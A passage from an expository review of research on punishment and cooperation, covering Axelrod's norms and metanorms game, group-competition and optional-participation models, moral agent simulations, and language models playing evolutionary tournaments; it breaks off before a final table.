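Punishment also creates a second dilemma. If the withholder gives in and contributes next time, the other four each gain 0.6, but only the punisher gave up any payoff to bring this about. Punishment is therefore a public good. A contributor who leaves punishing to others, known as a second-order free rider, earns 1.4 while the punisher earns 0.4. If selection removes the punishers because they earn less, withholders become common again.

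### Axelrod's norms game

Axelrod studied this problem in a 1986 paper on norms. By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when they do not. His simulation had 20 agents, each with two evolving traits that could take eight values from 0 to 1. Boldness determined when an agent defected, and vengefulness was the probability that it punished a defector it saw.

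In every round, each agent gets one chance to defect. Each chance comes with a random number S between 0 and 1, which is the probability that any given other agent will see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. A defection earns the defector 3 points and takes 1 from each of the others. Anyone who sees it may give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector. If all twenty agents defect and nobody punishes, each gains 3 points and loses 19 in every round.

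After four rounds, the agents reproduce according to how far they score above or below the average, much as in Axelrod's 1987 runs but without crossover. What matters is therefore an agent's score relative to the others, and on that measure punishing does not pay. A punisher loses 2 points. The defector loses 9, but spread over the other nineteen agents this lowers their average by only about 0.5, so the punisher falls behind. (In a population of five, the others' average would drop by 2.25, and the punisher would come out slightly ahead.)

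Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations and got three quite different outcomes. He nevertheless concluded that the norm would usually collapse, with boldness high and vengefulness close to zero.

Axelrod's remedy was the metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. If an agent sees a defection and doesn't punish it, each of the eighteen agents other than the defector notices with the same probability S and may give up 2 points to take 9 from the agent that failed to punish. A single trait governs both kinds of punishment, so an agent that readily punishes defectors is equally ready to punish those who don't. The norm became established in all five runs of this version. He claimed that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favorable enough.

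### Rebuilding the norms game

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, reimplemented Axelrod's game with and without metanorms and ran each version 1,000 times for up to a million generations. They confirmed that the norm almost always collapses without metanorms. With metanorms, they reproduced Axelrod's result at generation 100, when the norm was nearly always in place, but in longer runs it usually collapsed. The starting conditions made no difference in the long run, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other.

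Their analysis explains why the norm is fragile. Suppose every agent always punishes. A defector gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, which puts it 4 points ahead. Punishment takes an expected 19 × 9 × S = 171S from the defector and 2S from each of the others, so it loses 169S relative to them. Defecting is worthwhile only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. In a simplified version where boldness can take any value, the norm is stable at exactly this level of boldness.

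Agents with such low boldness defect only when they are unlikely to be seen, so anyone who fails to punish them is also unlikely to be seen. Not punishing saves 2 points and brings an expected penalty of 18 × 9 × S = 162S, so it is better than punishing when S, the chance of being seen, is below 1/81, or about 1.2%. If boldness falls a little below its stable level, most defections fall under this threshold, and agents that do not punish start to gain. As vengefulness declines, so does the risk from not punishing, and eventually boldness becomes advantageous again.

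The collapse can also start by chance. When nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so it can drift downward, as the ability to retaliate does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. By the time somebody defects, there may be too few punishers left to stop defection from spreading.

Galan and Izquierdo changed several of Axelrod's choices to see which ones mattered.

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
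| --- | --- |
| Mutation ten times rarer | The norm collapsed much sooner and was less likely to recover |
| Cost and size of fines for not punishing, both divided by 10 | The norm collapsed quickly |
| Temptation to defect raised from 3 to 10 | The norm held in almost all runs |
| Each offspring copies the better of two randomly chosen agents | The norm collapsed quickly, in nearly every run |

The first result arose because frequent mutation kept producing bold agents, and punishing them kept vengefulness useful. This is surprising, since mutation usually disturbs a settled population. The temptation result has a similar explanation. With a temptation of 10, the stable level of boldness rises to 11/169, or 6.5%. Agents then defect in front of more witnesses, and those who fail to punish are more likely to be caught. A stronger temptation to break a norm can therefore make it easier to enforce,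 provided the same trait controls punishing defectors and punishing bystanders. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would be unlikely to last if agents could follow it without enforcing it.

The smaller fines may damage Axelrod's conclusion more than any other change. In his version, an agent can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but could in principle lose 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's remark that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who don't complain about it. When the fines for failing to punish were smaller, and so closer to this everyday behavior, metanorms did not keep the norm from collapsing even in the short run.

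### Competition between groups

Metanorms penalize players who don't punish. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) instead examines how the payoff lost by punishing changes as punishers become common. In the five-player game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, however many others contribute. Punishing lowers it by 4 when four players withhold, by 1 when one does, and not at all when everybody contributes. Once punishers have made withholding rare, selection within the group acts only weakly against them, so a weak force in their favor can sustain them.

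In this model, competition between groups spreads punishment. The population has 128 groups, and at the start one contains only punishers and the others only defectors. Individuals tend to copy people who do better, mostly in their own group but occasionally in another. Sometimes two groups come into conflict. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of it replaces the loser.

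Competition between groups sustained cooperation only in very small groups when there was no punishment, but with punishment, cooperation remained common in groups of around a hundred, which is closer to the size of the small societies in which people lived for most of prehistory. For this to happen, groups had to come into conflict often enough, and movement between them had to be limited, because mixing removes the differences that group competition acts on. Punishers also had to lose less as defectors became rarer. When they lost a fixed amount regardless of the number of defectors, punishment no longer helped.

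Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested two predictions of this account on people. If punishment evolved through competition between groups, people should punish defectors more when their group is competing with another, but they should not punish cooperators any more than usual. Both predictions held, although people might also punish defectors more under competition simply because defectors then do their group more harm.

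Others doubt that group competition is necessary. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that earlier models made punishment look worse for the punisher than it is. Those models usually required punishers to punish every free rider, and the fine lowered the free rider's score without changing what it did next. In Krasnow and colleagues' simulations, agents did not have to punish every time, and a punished free rider could start contributing. In the five-player game, a free rider who starts contributing adds 0.6 to the punisher's score each round, so a punisher who gave up 1 to impose the fine is ahead after two rounds. Under these conditions, punishment could evolve through individual selection. This works only where people meet repeatedly, whereas Boyd and colleagues wanted to explain why people punish strangers they will not meet again.

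### The option to abstain

Neither account explains how punishment gets started. A lone punisher among four withholders contributes, pays for four fines and ends up with a payoff of −4.4, while each withholder gets −0.4. Boyd and colleagues avoided the problem by starting one group with only punishers.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, found that punishers can become established if players are allowed to stay out of the game. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* analyzes a version with a population of 100 players who meet in groups of five. A player who stays out, called a loner, always gets 1, which is more than the 0 each player gets when nobody contributes but less than the 2 each gets when everybody does. The other three strategies are contributing, contributing and punishing, and defecting, which means taking part without contributing.

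The population goes around in a cycle:

- When everyone defects, a loner earns 1 against their 0, so loners take over.
- Among loners, two contributors who meet earn 2 each, so contributors can spread, whether or not they punish. With only two taking part, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its giver, so there is not even a temptation to withhold.
- If the contributors do not punish, defectors soon exploit them, and the cycle starts again.
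- If the contributors do punish, defectors cannot get in. The population leaves this state only if contributors who do not punish become common by chance, which takes a long time because they earn no more than the punishers.

Punishers are therefore the most common type in the long run, even though every state eventually gives way to another. In a compulsory game there are no loners to displace the defectors, so defection prevails. In Scientific American's *The Roots of Punishment*, Sigmund, one of the researchers, calls it a game of cops and robbers that the robbers win when it is compulsory and the cops win when it is optional. In a commentary published with the paper, Boyd and Mathew (2007) considered it the first cogent explanation of how punishment could become established.

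This condition is demanding because loners must be able to do without the public good, neither helping to produce it nor benefiting from it. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a tutorial accompanying the model, gives the climate as an example of a joint enterprise that nobody can leave and in which defection is widespread.

### Punishing cooperators

In Hauert and colleagues' model, only contributors could punish, and they could punish only defectors. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed both restrictions. Each strategy combines a choice to contribute, defect or stay out as a loner with separate choices about whether to punish contributors, defectors and loners, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Punishment no longer increased cooperation, and selection favored substantial levels of antisocial punishment, meaning punishment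 of contributors.

This can happen when loners punish contributors. In the smaller model, cooperation restarts when two contributors meet among loners. If the three loners in their group each take 1 point from both of them, the contributors end up with −1 instead of 2 and die out. The loners in that group also lose points by punishing, but most loners never meet a contributor and still get 1. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mostly a way to protect oneself against potential competitors, and report that their experiments with people agreed with the model.

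The outcome thus depends on which strategies the modeler allows, not just how many. In 2012, Julián García and Arne Traulsen proposed an intermediate set in which loners can neither punish nor be punished. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* compares all three sets.

| Number of strategies | Who can punish whom | How many contribute | Long-run outcome under strong selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
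| 4 | Contributors can punish defectors | 2 | Mostly cooperation |
| 9 | Anyone who takes part can punish anyone else who does | 4 | The same as with 4 |
| 24 | Anyone can punish anyone | 8 | Cooperation collapses |

Antisocial punishment by defectors alone does not destroy cooperation here, but cooperation collapses when loners are also involved in punishing. Whether loners should be involved depends on what the game represents. In a group hunt, someone who stayed at home could not have seen who slacked off and so has no basis for punishing anyone. It is less clear whether the hunters would punish someone for staying at home.

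People punish contributors in experiments. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) had 118 people play in groups of twelve, larger than the usual four, and found that participants directed their punishment at the highest contributors. A model that rules out antisocial punishment in advance therefore omits a real behavior that could change its result.

More recent work has studied whether players can organize punishment instead of each acting alone. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allowed all possible strategies and found that coordinated punishment could still emerge from individual interactions. It did not last indefinitely, because opportunists exploited it and antisocial players could coordinate too. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour,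 2021) treated the resources for punishment as a second public good and found that altruistic punishment could evolve without group competition or any other mechanism that favors cooperation.

To study coordination in people, Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten undergraduates play ten anonymous rounds. Players could send messages and punish defection, and the effect of punishment depended on how many joined in. Each group then left written advice for the next one, or some of its members stayed on. Over these "generations", the groups became better at punishing defection together, which shows that people can pass on a practice of joint punishment. Unlike the agents in the simulations above, these players could talk and give advice.

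### Cooperation or anything else

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" argues that punishment can sustain any behavior, not just cooperation. A norm that evolves through punishment is therefore not necessarily moral.

Suppose a group of five has a rule that everyone must burn one unit, and everyone punishes those who refuse. A member who complies loses 1, while a member who refuses is fined 1 by each of the other four and loses 4. Obeying is the better choice, although everyone would be better off without the rule. Punishers also lose nothing by enforcing the rule as long as everyone obeys, which is the same property that allowed punishers to last in the model of Boyd and colleagues. Danielson points out that Tit for Tat is one of infinitely many feasible norms. This applies even more strongly here,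 since punishment makes many norms feasible that reciprocity would not.

Competition between groups would tend to eliminate wasteful rules, because a group that burns its own resources should lose to one that pools them. But it also favors rules that help a group win, and some of those are unjust.

For example, a rule might require one particular member to contribute every time and exempt the other four. Using the payoffs above, that member loses 0.4 a round and each of the others gains 0.6. Refusing would bring four fines, which would cost the member far more than obeying. The group earns 2 in total, while a group of defectors earns 0. The four who benefit also have more reason to enforce this rule than members of a fair group have to enforce theirs, because they never have to follow it.

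## Moral types competing in simulated societies

In the punishment games, a payoff table sets the value of each act. Some researchers have replaced the table with a small simulated world in which agents look for food, have children and die. A way of treating others spreads there only if the agents who follow it live long enough to reproduce. The value of stealing, sharing or rescuing depends on who is nearby and how hungry they are. These worlds are more like the situations people call moral, but their designers must make many more decisions.

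### Stealing and sharing on a grid

In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) set out to test evolutionary ethics, the theory that natural selection gave people a moral sense because moral behavior helped them survive. They put 200 agents on a grid of 30 × 30 cells where food appears at random. Each agent loses 10 units of health every round and dies when its health runs out, or after 100 rounds at the latest.

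Each agent has five to seven rules. Each rule has up to two tests, such as whether the closest agent is younger than 10 rounds, and one of four actions: wander, forage, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or give another agent a quarter of its own health. An agent forages by instinct when none of its rules applies. Agents can mate once they are 18 rounds old and have 50 units of health. The child takes each part of its rules from one parent or the other at random, with a 2% chance of mutation.

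Spronck and Berendsen classified the actions into moral types in advance, by whether they benefit the agent and whether they benefit society. Foraging and wandering count as social investment, stealing as destructive egoism and sharing as true altruism. A society's "common moral sense" is the mix of these types among its adults' actions during the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds. The table gives averages over 20 runs of each version. Nearly all the remaining actions were foraging.

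| Version of the society | Stealing | Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 45.9% | 0.2% |
| Weak children, parents share by instinct | 29.3% | 0.8% |
| Weak children, 900 agents at the start, no stealing allowed | – | 15.5% |
| Agents remember how others treated them | 36.5% | 0.4% |
| Reputation reflects an agent's whole record | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| One gift earns a good reputation for life | 37.8% | 3.7% |
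| One theft earns a bad reputation for life | 20.0% | 0.2% |

In the basic version, theft was another way to eat, and nothing deterred it. Agents stole even more when food was plentiful. Giving them memory did not lead them to share. Spronck and Berendsen think this is because the agents lived too briefly and moved around too much to meet the same partner often. Tit for Tat also fails when partners rarely meet again.

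The 15.5% figure comes only from societies that survived. When Spronck and Berendsen made children too weak to feed themselves for their first five rounds, all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Societies survived once parents had an instinct to share with their own children, but the researchers did not count instinctive gifts as part of the moral sense. They then removed the instinct, filled every cell with an agent and abolished theft, and only 20 of 2,000 societies survived. A society could hardly last unless parents fed their children, so sharing was almost certain to appear among the survivors. The 1% survival rate is therefore a better guide to how easily parental care evolved from random rules.

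The moral labels are also crude because an act gets the same label whatever its target. When a single theft ruined an agent's reputation for life, agents evolved rules for stealing from known thieves, and many thieves died before they could mate. Robbing a thief was still labeled destructive egoism. Feeding one's own child was labeled true altruism, although the child carries many of its parent's rules. Spronck and Berendsen conclude that their results lend credibility to evolutionary ethics, but they also report that the moral sense that evolved was almost always "decidedly egoistic".

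### Virtues in BridgeWorld

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, gave his agents character traits instead of rules. He drew on virtue ethics, which treats good character as more basic than right action. In his simulation, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island without food. Every day each agent crosses one of four bridges to an outer island. Food grows on only one of these islands, and its location changes every four days. Agents fall into the water on one crossing in ten.

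Agents can ask one another where the food is, call for help when they fall into the water, and beg. How an agent responds depends on its honesty, generosity and courage, each a number between −1 and 1. It tells the truth if its honesty is above zero, gives food if its generosity is above zero, and attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which is a random number in the same range.

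The odds of rescue make courage a matter of balance. If the current has strength s, a rescue succeeds with probability (1 − s)/2, and otherwise both agents drown. An attempt therefore leads to 1 + s deaths on average, against one death if nobody tries, so it saves lives only when s is below zero. If everyone has courage c and someone is always near enough to help, the average number of deaths per fall is

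(3 + c²)/4.

The expected number of deaths per fall is 0.75 at c = 0 and 1 at either extreme, so total recklessness saves no more lives than total cowardice. Aristotle held that a virtue lies between two vices, and courage does so in BridgeWorld because of the odds Stenseke chose. With about ten falls a day, even a perfectly courageous population would lose seven or eight agents daily.

The agents learn by adjusting these numbers. After each response, an agent checks whether the response served its goal, which Stenseke calls eudaimonia (Greek for "flourishing"), and strengthens or weakens the trait that produced it. A selfish goal rewards ignoring other agents in need. A praise-and-blame goal rewards whatever other agents praise, which is honesty, gifts and rescues. Stenseke also used a selfish-selfless hybrid goal, which he does not define. In some runs, agents could copy the virtues of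 a more successful agent with the same goal, whom he calls a moral exemplar.

| Agents' goal | Deaths per day | Deaths per day with exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | – |
| Selfish | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise and blame | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| Selfish-selfless hybrid | 9.2 | 9.0 |

The figures are means of ten runs. Stenseke divides deaths per day by five, and the table undoes that division. Learning from praise and blame did only slightly better than no learning. Agents learn to be reckless because others praise a rescue no matter how strong the current is.

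The runs without learning show the effect of selection alone. A dead agent's replacement usually received the average virtues of two randomly chosen agents, and occasionally random virtues. In the run Stenseke describes, average courage fell to −0.45 and average generosity to −0.28, because agents who sacrificed themselves died more often. The hybrid population did better because the designer had given it a different goal.

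Each population also contained only one kind of goal, so the death rates measure how well a uniform population survives, not whether selfish agents could invade it. Stenseke expects freeloaders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population. His account of begging also needs checking, because he writes that selfish agents are more likely to beg, but his published formula makes generous agents beg more. It is also debatable whether a number that triggers a rescue should be called courage.

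### Hunter-gatherers run by a language model

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, did put different moral types into the same population. A language model, a program trained on human writing to produce text, makes each agent's decisions in a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society. Written instructions give every agent one of four types:

- Universal agents care about everyone, even those who have hurt them. They never rob or fight, but they may stop working with someone who exploits them.
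- Reciprocal agents help universal agents and other reciprocal agents, and may harm the rest.
- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents want a long life and many children, but do nothing for those children.

A run starts with eight agents, two of each type, and lasts 80 steps. Agents gather plants, hunt, reproduce, send messages, give away health points, rob and fight. Hunting yields the most when several agents cooperate, but whoever strikes the final blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. The first agents start at age 10 and no agent lives past 20, so a type can last only if its members reproduce.

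Zhou and colleagues ran a baseline with plentiful food, two rounds of communication before each round of hunting or gathering, and labels that showed everyone's type. They then changed one condition at a time. A type survives a run if at least one member is alive at step 80, so several types can survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Everyone died |
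| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One round of communication | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **10** | **8** | **4** | **2** |

### Why families did well and then failed

The health rules for reproduction explain much of the baseline result. An agent needs 12 health points to reproduce and loses 10 when it does, so a parent that reproduces as soon as it can is left with 2. The child starts with 3 and needs someone to feed it, but selfish parents do not feed their children.

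Kin-focused parents waste less health. An agent that dies of old age loses whatever health it has left, so a kin-focused parent nearing age 20 gives its remaining health to its children. In the baseline, these families also benefited from universal agents, who helped them on hunts without asking for anything back. The families used the surplus to have more children, and once a family was large enough, its members could hunt together and no longer needed outsiders.

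The same strategy failed when a parent had nothing to fall back on. In one run with a single round of communication, a kin-focused agent with 15 points had a child, which left it with 5. It gave 2 to the child, could not gather enough plants, and starved. The child died soon afterwards. Kin-focused agents survived in six of the eight baseline runs but in none of the eight runs with scarce food or less communication. This is the best-supported difference in the study, since a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 286 tries if the settings made no difference.

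Reciprocal agents did well in those two settings, surviving in all six runs that had any survivors. When food was scarce, they shared within a coalition and kept free riders out. In one run, a reciprocal agent proposed at the first step that the group eliminate both selfish agents once it was strong enough, though neither had harmed anyone yet. This agent acted on their label as selfish, which makes it closer to Gauthier's conditional cooperator than to Tit for Tat.

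The two selfish agents in that run made the task easier. One attacked the other without provocation, reasoning that an agent of its own type was its most dangerous rival. Both died by step 15 without having children. Zhou and colleagues call this self-purging and rightly describe it as rare.

The rules of the simulation also put selfish agents at a disadvantage. All agents were equally strong, so the published formula gives a robbery a 60% chance of success. According to the agents' instructions, a successful robbery brings 3 points and every attempt uses 1, for an average gain of 0.8. Gathering plants brings up to 9 points with no risk when plants are available. Robbers might have done better if their victims had been richer.

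### The cost of judging others

Universal agents survived all four runs in which agents could not see one another's types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to what they call the cost of moral judgment. A reciprocal agent spends part of its short life finding out whom to trust, and it sometimes loses an ally by mistaking a cooperative agent for a selfish one. A universal agent cooperates without making this judgment, and others seldom misjudge it because it never does anything that looks hostile.

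Hiding agents' types also changed how the other types fared. Kin-focused agents looked cooperative until others noticed that they helped only their relatives. Selfish agents had time to reproduce before others recognized them, and their families lasted about 30 steps longer than when types were visible. Once their neighbors noticed that these families never gave anything away, they left them out of hunts, and the families starved.

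The idea fits Gauthier's model, in which conditional cooperation also depends on good recognition. When recognition gets worse, cooperators who don't rely on it do relatively better, provided there are few exploiters to take advantage of them. Only a quarter of the founders here were selfish. The universal agents' instructions also allowed them to withdraw from anyone who exploited them, so they were not quite unconditional cooperators.

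Zhou and colleagues write that universal agents lead precisely when judging others takes a lot of effort, citing the runs with hidden types and those with a single round of communication. The evidence is weaker than their explanation suggests. In their own table, reciprocal agents did better with one round of communication, surviving in three runs while universal agents survived in two. That leaves the four runs with hidden types, and universal agents survived in all of them. But they survived in eight of the twelve runs across the baseline and hidden-type settings, and if hiding types made no difference, all four hidden-type runs would still be among those eight about one time in seven.

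Survival is also a lenient measure, because a single agent alive at step 80 counts as much as a thriving family. Zhou and colleagues chose 80 steps because, in most simulations, at most one type was left after that. Yet the 18 runs with survivors averaged nearly two surviving types, so many were still undecided when they stopped.

### What was free to evolve

The moral types in Zhou and colleagues' simulation could not change, although the researchers present it as a study of how morality evolves. They wrote the four descriptions, and every child inherited its parent's type exactly, without mutation. Selection could therefore only change how many agents had each type, the same limit that Hoffmann saw in Axelrod's replicator runs. The researchers accept that each agent follows its instructions and claim only that the instructions do not determine which type wins, which is fair but narrower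 than the title suggests.

The study's main check tests whether agents act according to their assigned moral types. Another language model inferred each agent's type from its behavior, with an accuracy of about 0.89. This confirms that the "universal" agents behaved differently from the "selfish" ones, but it cannot show that any of these dispositions would have arisen in a population that lacked them.

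Besides assigning the types, the instructions required every agent to fill in a memory form after each hunt, recording who had struck the prey, whether the winner had shared fairly and whether it was a free rider. The form included stages of retaliation, and agents were told to start planning it if the winner had not shared after three steps. Zhou and colleagues list punishment among the effects that emerged from the agents' interactions, but the form had already suggested it. The model was also trained on human writing, which is full of ideas about loyalty, fairness and revenge, so its agents may partly repeat what people already believe about such societies.

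The robustness tests mostly concern the baseline. Kin-focused agents survived in seven of eight runs with the model Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5, close to the six of eight in the main runs. With 16 founders instead of eight, they survived in two of four runs. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the other three settings with other models or larger populations, so the universal agents' perfect record with hidden types comes from four runs of one model. More runs would be affordable. The researchers estimate a full run costs about $38, so 200 runs would cost roughly $7,600.

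The agents' instructions give prey animals about 13 health points and plants a regrowth time of 20 steps, but the table of settings lists 5 points and 10 steps, so anyone who repeats the experiment will first have to settle which values to use. Letting children inherit slightly altered instructions would also be worthwhile, because a type could then drift toward selfishness or generosity over the generations. Spronck and Berendsen's agents could change in this way, and most of their societies ended up foraging and stealing.

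## Language models in evolutionary tournaments

Zhou and colleagues built a new world for their language-model agents. Other researchers have put language models into the standard games, where we can compare the results with forty years of simulations. Axelrod's populations began as random strings, but a language model's training text includes the literature on Tit for Tat, so a population of language models that cooperates may have been inclined to do so from the start.

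### Choosing moves or writing strategies

Researchers have used language models in two ways. A model can play the game directly, in which case it receives the rules, the payoffs and the history of the match before every round and replies with a move. A model can also write a complete strategy in ordinary language before any game begins. A second request turns that text into a short program, which then plays like any entry in Axelrod's tournaments.

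A model that plays move by move can respond to anything, but it may misread the game. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) warns that weak arithmetic may keep models from understanding payoffs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues chose written strategies partly because earlier research had found that models asked for single moves could fail to notice that an opponent was copying them. People can also read and test a written strategy before anyone uses it.

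In both designs, selection changes how many players use a given model, or a given instruction to it, but not the model itself. Newer versions have superseded every model in the 2024 and 2025 studies below, and the 2026 studies also used models that are no longer their developers' latest.

### Tournaments of different lengths

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models choose every move. The models played against ten hand-written strategies, including Tit for Tat, Pavlov and a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and picks the best reply. Each tournament started with 24 players, two of every type, and ran for five phases. After each phase, a type's number of copies changed with the square of its average score relative to the mean.

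The prompt stated the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 10% and 25%, another round is likely enough for Tit for Tat to be a best reply to itself. At 75%, a match lasts 1.3 rounds on average, so a constant defector averages about 5.3 points against Tit for Tat, while a cooperator averages 4.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini: cooperation | OpenAI: cooperation | Gemini: final copies | OpenAI: final copies |
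| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Same | 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Same | 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Same | 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Same, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |

The models differed most clearly in the 75% tournament. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had disappeared by the third phase. Suspicious Tit for Tat, which opens with a defection, took the eight places that Gemini did not.

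The other rows are much weaker evidence of which model is fitter. Each tournament ran only once, and rounding to whole copies hid small differences. A type with two copies had to score about 12% above the mean to gain a third, or about 13% below it to lose one. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no type gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this length an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot", but rounding could produce the same result.

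A seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic, and started with four copies each of the three language models, the Bayesian program and a random player. All three language models cooperated in more than 90% of their moves and differed mainly in what they did after a defection. In the round after an opponent exploited them, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

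### Aggressive and cooperative instructions

Willis and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). GPT-4o then turned all of them into code. Each of twelve players had an attitude and, for every match of 1,000 rounds, drew a strategy with that attitude at random. After all the players had played one another, the program replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, chosen with a probability proportional to its score. This continued until all the players had the same attitude.

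If attitude made no difference, aggressive players would take over in a third of the runs that started with four players of each kind, and in two thirds of those that started with eight aggressive players. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the lowest and highest share of runs that aggressive players won, across models and styles of prompt.

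| Starting population | If attitude made no difference | Willis and colleagues | Zúñiga Bolívar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four of each, no noise | 33% | 4% to 19% | 2% to 27% |
| Four of each, 10% noise | 33% | 15% to 37% | 14% to 40% |
| Eight aggressive, no noise | 67% | 35% to 66% | 12% to 65% |
| Eight aggressive, 10% noise | 67% | 41% to 63% | 52% to 77% |

Without noise, aggressive players won less often in most conditions than they would have if attitude made no difference, and they did not win more often in any condition. When they started as the majority, they roughly matched that baseline with one prompt style for GPT-4o and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noise helped them in most conditions, and Willis and colleagues suggest this may be because it makes deliberate defections look accidental. In the 2026 extension, with noise and a mostly aggressive starting population, only the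 aggressive players written by the two Gemini models won more than 67% of runs.

A victory for the aggressive attitude does not always mean mutual defection, because "aggressive" describes the instruction rather than the resulting behaviour. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with one another in under 1% of moves, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's did so in 41%. Asking models to criticise and rewrite their strategies usually made the aggressive ones more successful, partly because they cooperated more. Both studies treat this increased success as a risk because it makes aggressive instructions more attractive to users.

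Zúñiga Bolívar calls the developer the strongest correlate of the outcome. However, each model also coded its own strategies, so differences in coding could look like differences in disposition. Results also varied between models from the same developer. With the plainest prompt and an equal start, aggressive players won 14% of runs for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for its Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition had 500 runs, five times as many as in the original, but they all used the same 25 strategies per attitude. The extra runs therefore give more information about luck in the selection process than about what the model would write if asked again.

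### Giving across generations

An earlier experiment let the strategies themselves change. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play the donor game, in which one player may give up part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a recipient could not return a gift directly. A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. The game thus tests indirect reciprocity, treating others according to how they have treated third parties.

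Twelve agents each wrote a one-sentence strategy and played twelve rounds, starting with 10 units apiece. The richest six survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined them. The tournament ran for ten generations. If every agent always gave away all its units, the average agent would finish a generation with 30,720 units.

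Vallinder and Hughes made five runs with each of three models. Agents gave more over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same with Gemini 1.5 Flash and less with GPT-4o. In the examples they print, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% of its resources in the first generation to 62% in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

Even Claude's populations failed to build cooperation in two of their five runs. Agents in those runs gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, against 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations fail if their initial giving is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish one, since the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting values by chance one time in ten.

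The researchers also let donors spend resources to reduce a recipient's by twice that amount. Claude's populations grew richer on average, although its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the gain may have been partly luck, since results varied a lot between runs. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and grew poorer.

The increase in giving could come from how the models rewrite strategies rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to rewrite strategies in one direction, its populations will drift that way even when generosity brings no advantage. Akdeniz and van Veelen raised a similar objection to random mutants in the ultimatum game. Vallinder and Hughes suggest testing new agents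 against a fixed population, which would separate the effect of rewriting from that of selection.

### Four players or sixty-four

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, returned to written strategies and used larger groups. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. These were a public goods game; a collective risk game, in which everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes; and a common pool game, in which players harvest a resource that recovers only if enough of them hold back. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

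The researchers simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In every generation, a user compared results with a random peer and was more likely to copy that peer's choice the better the peer had done. After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this:

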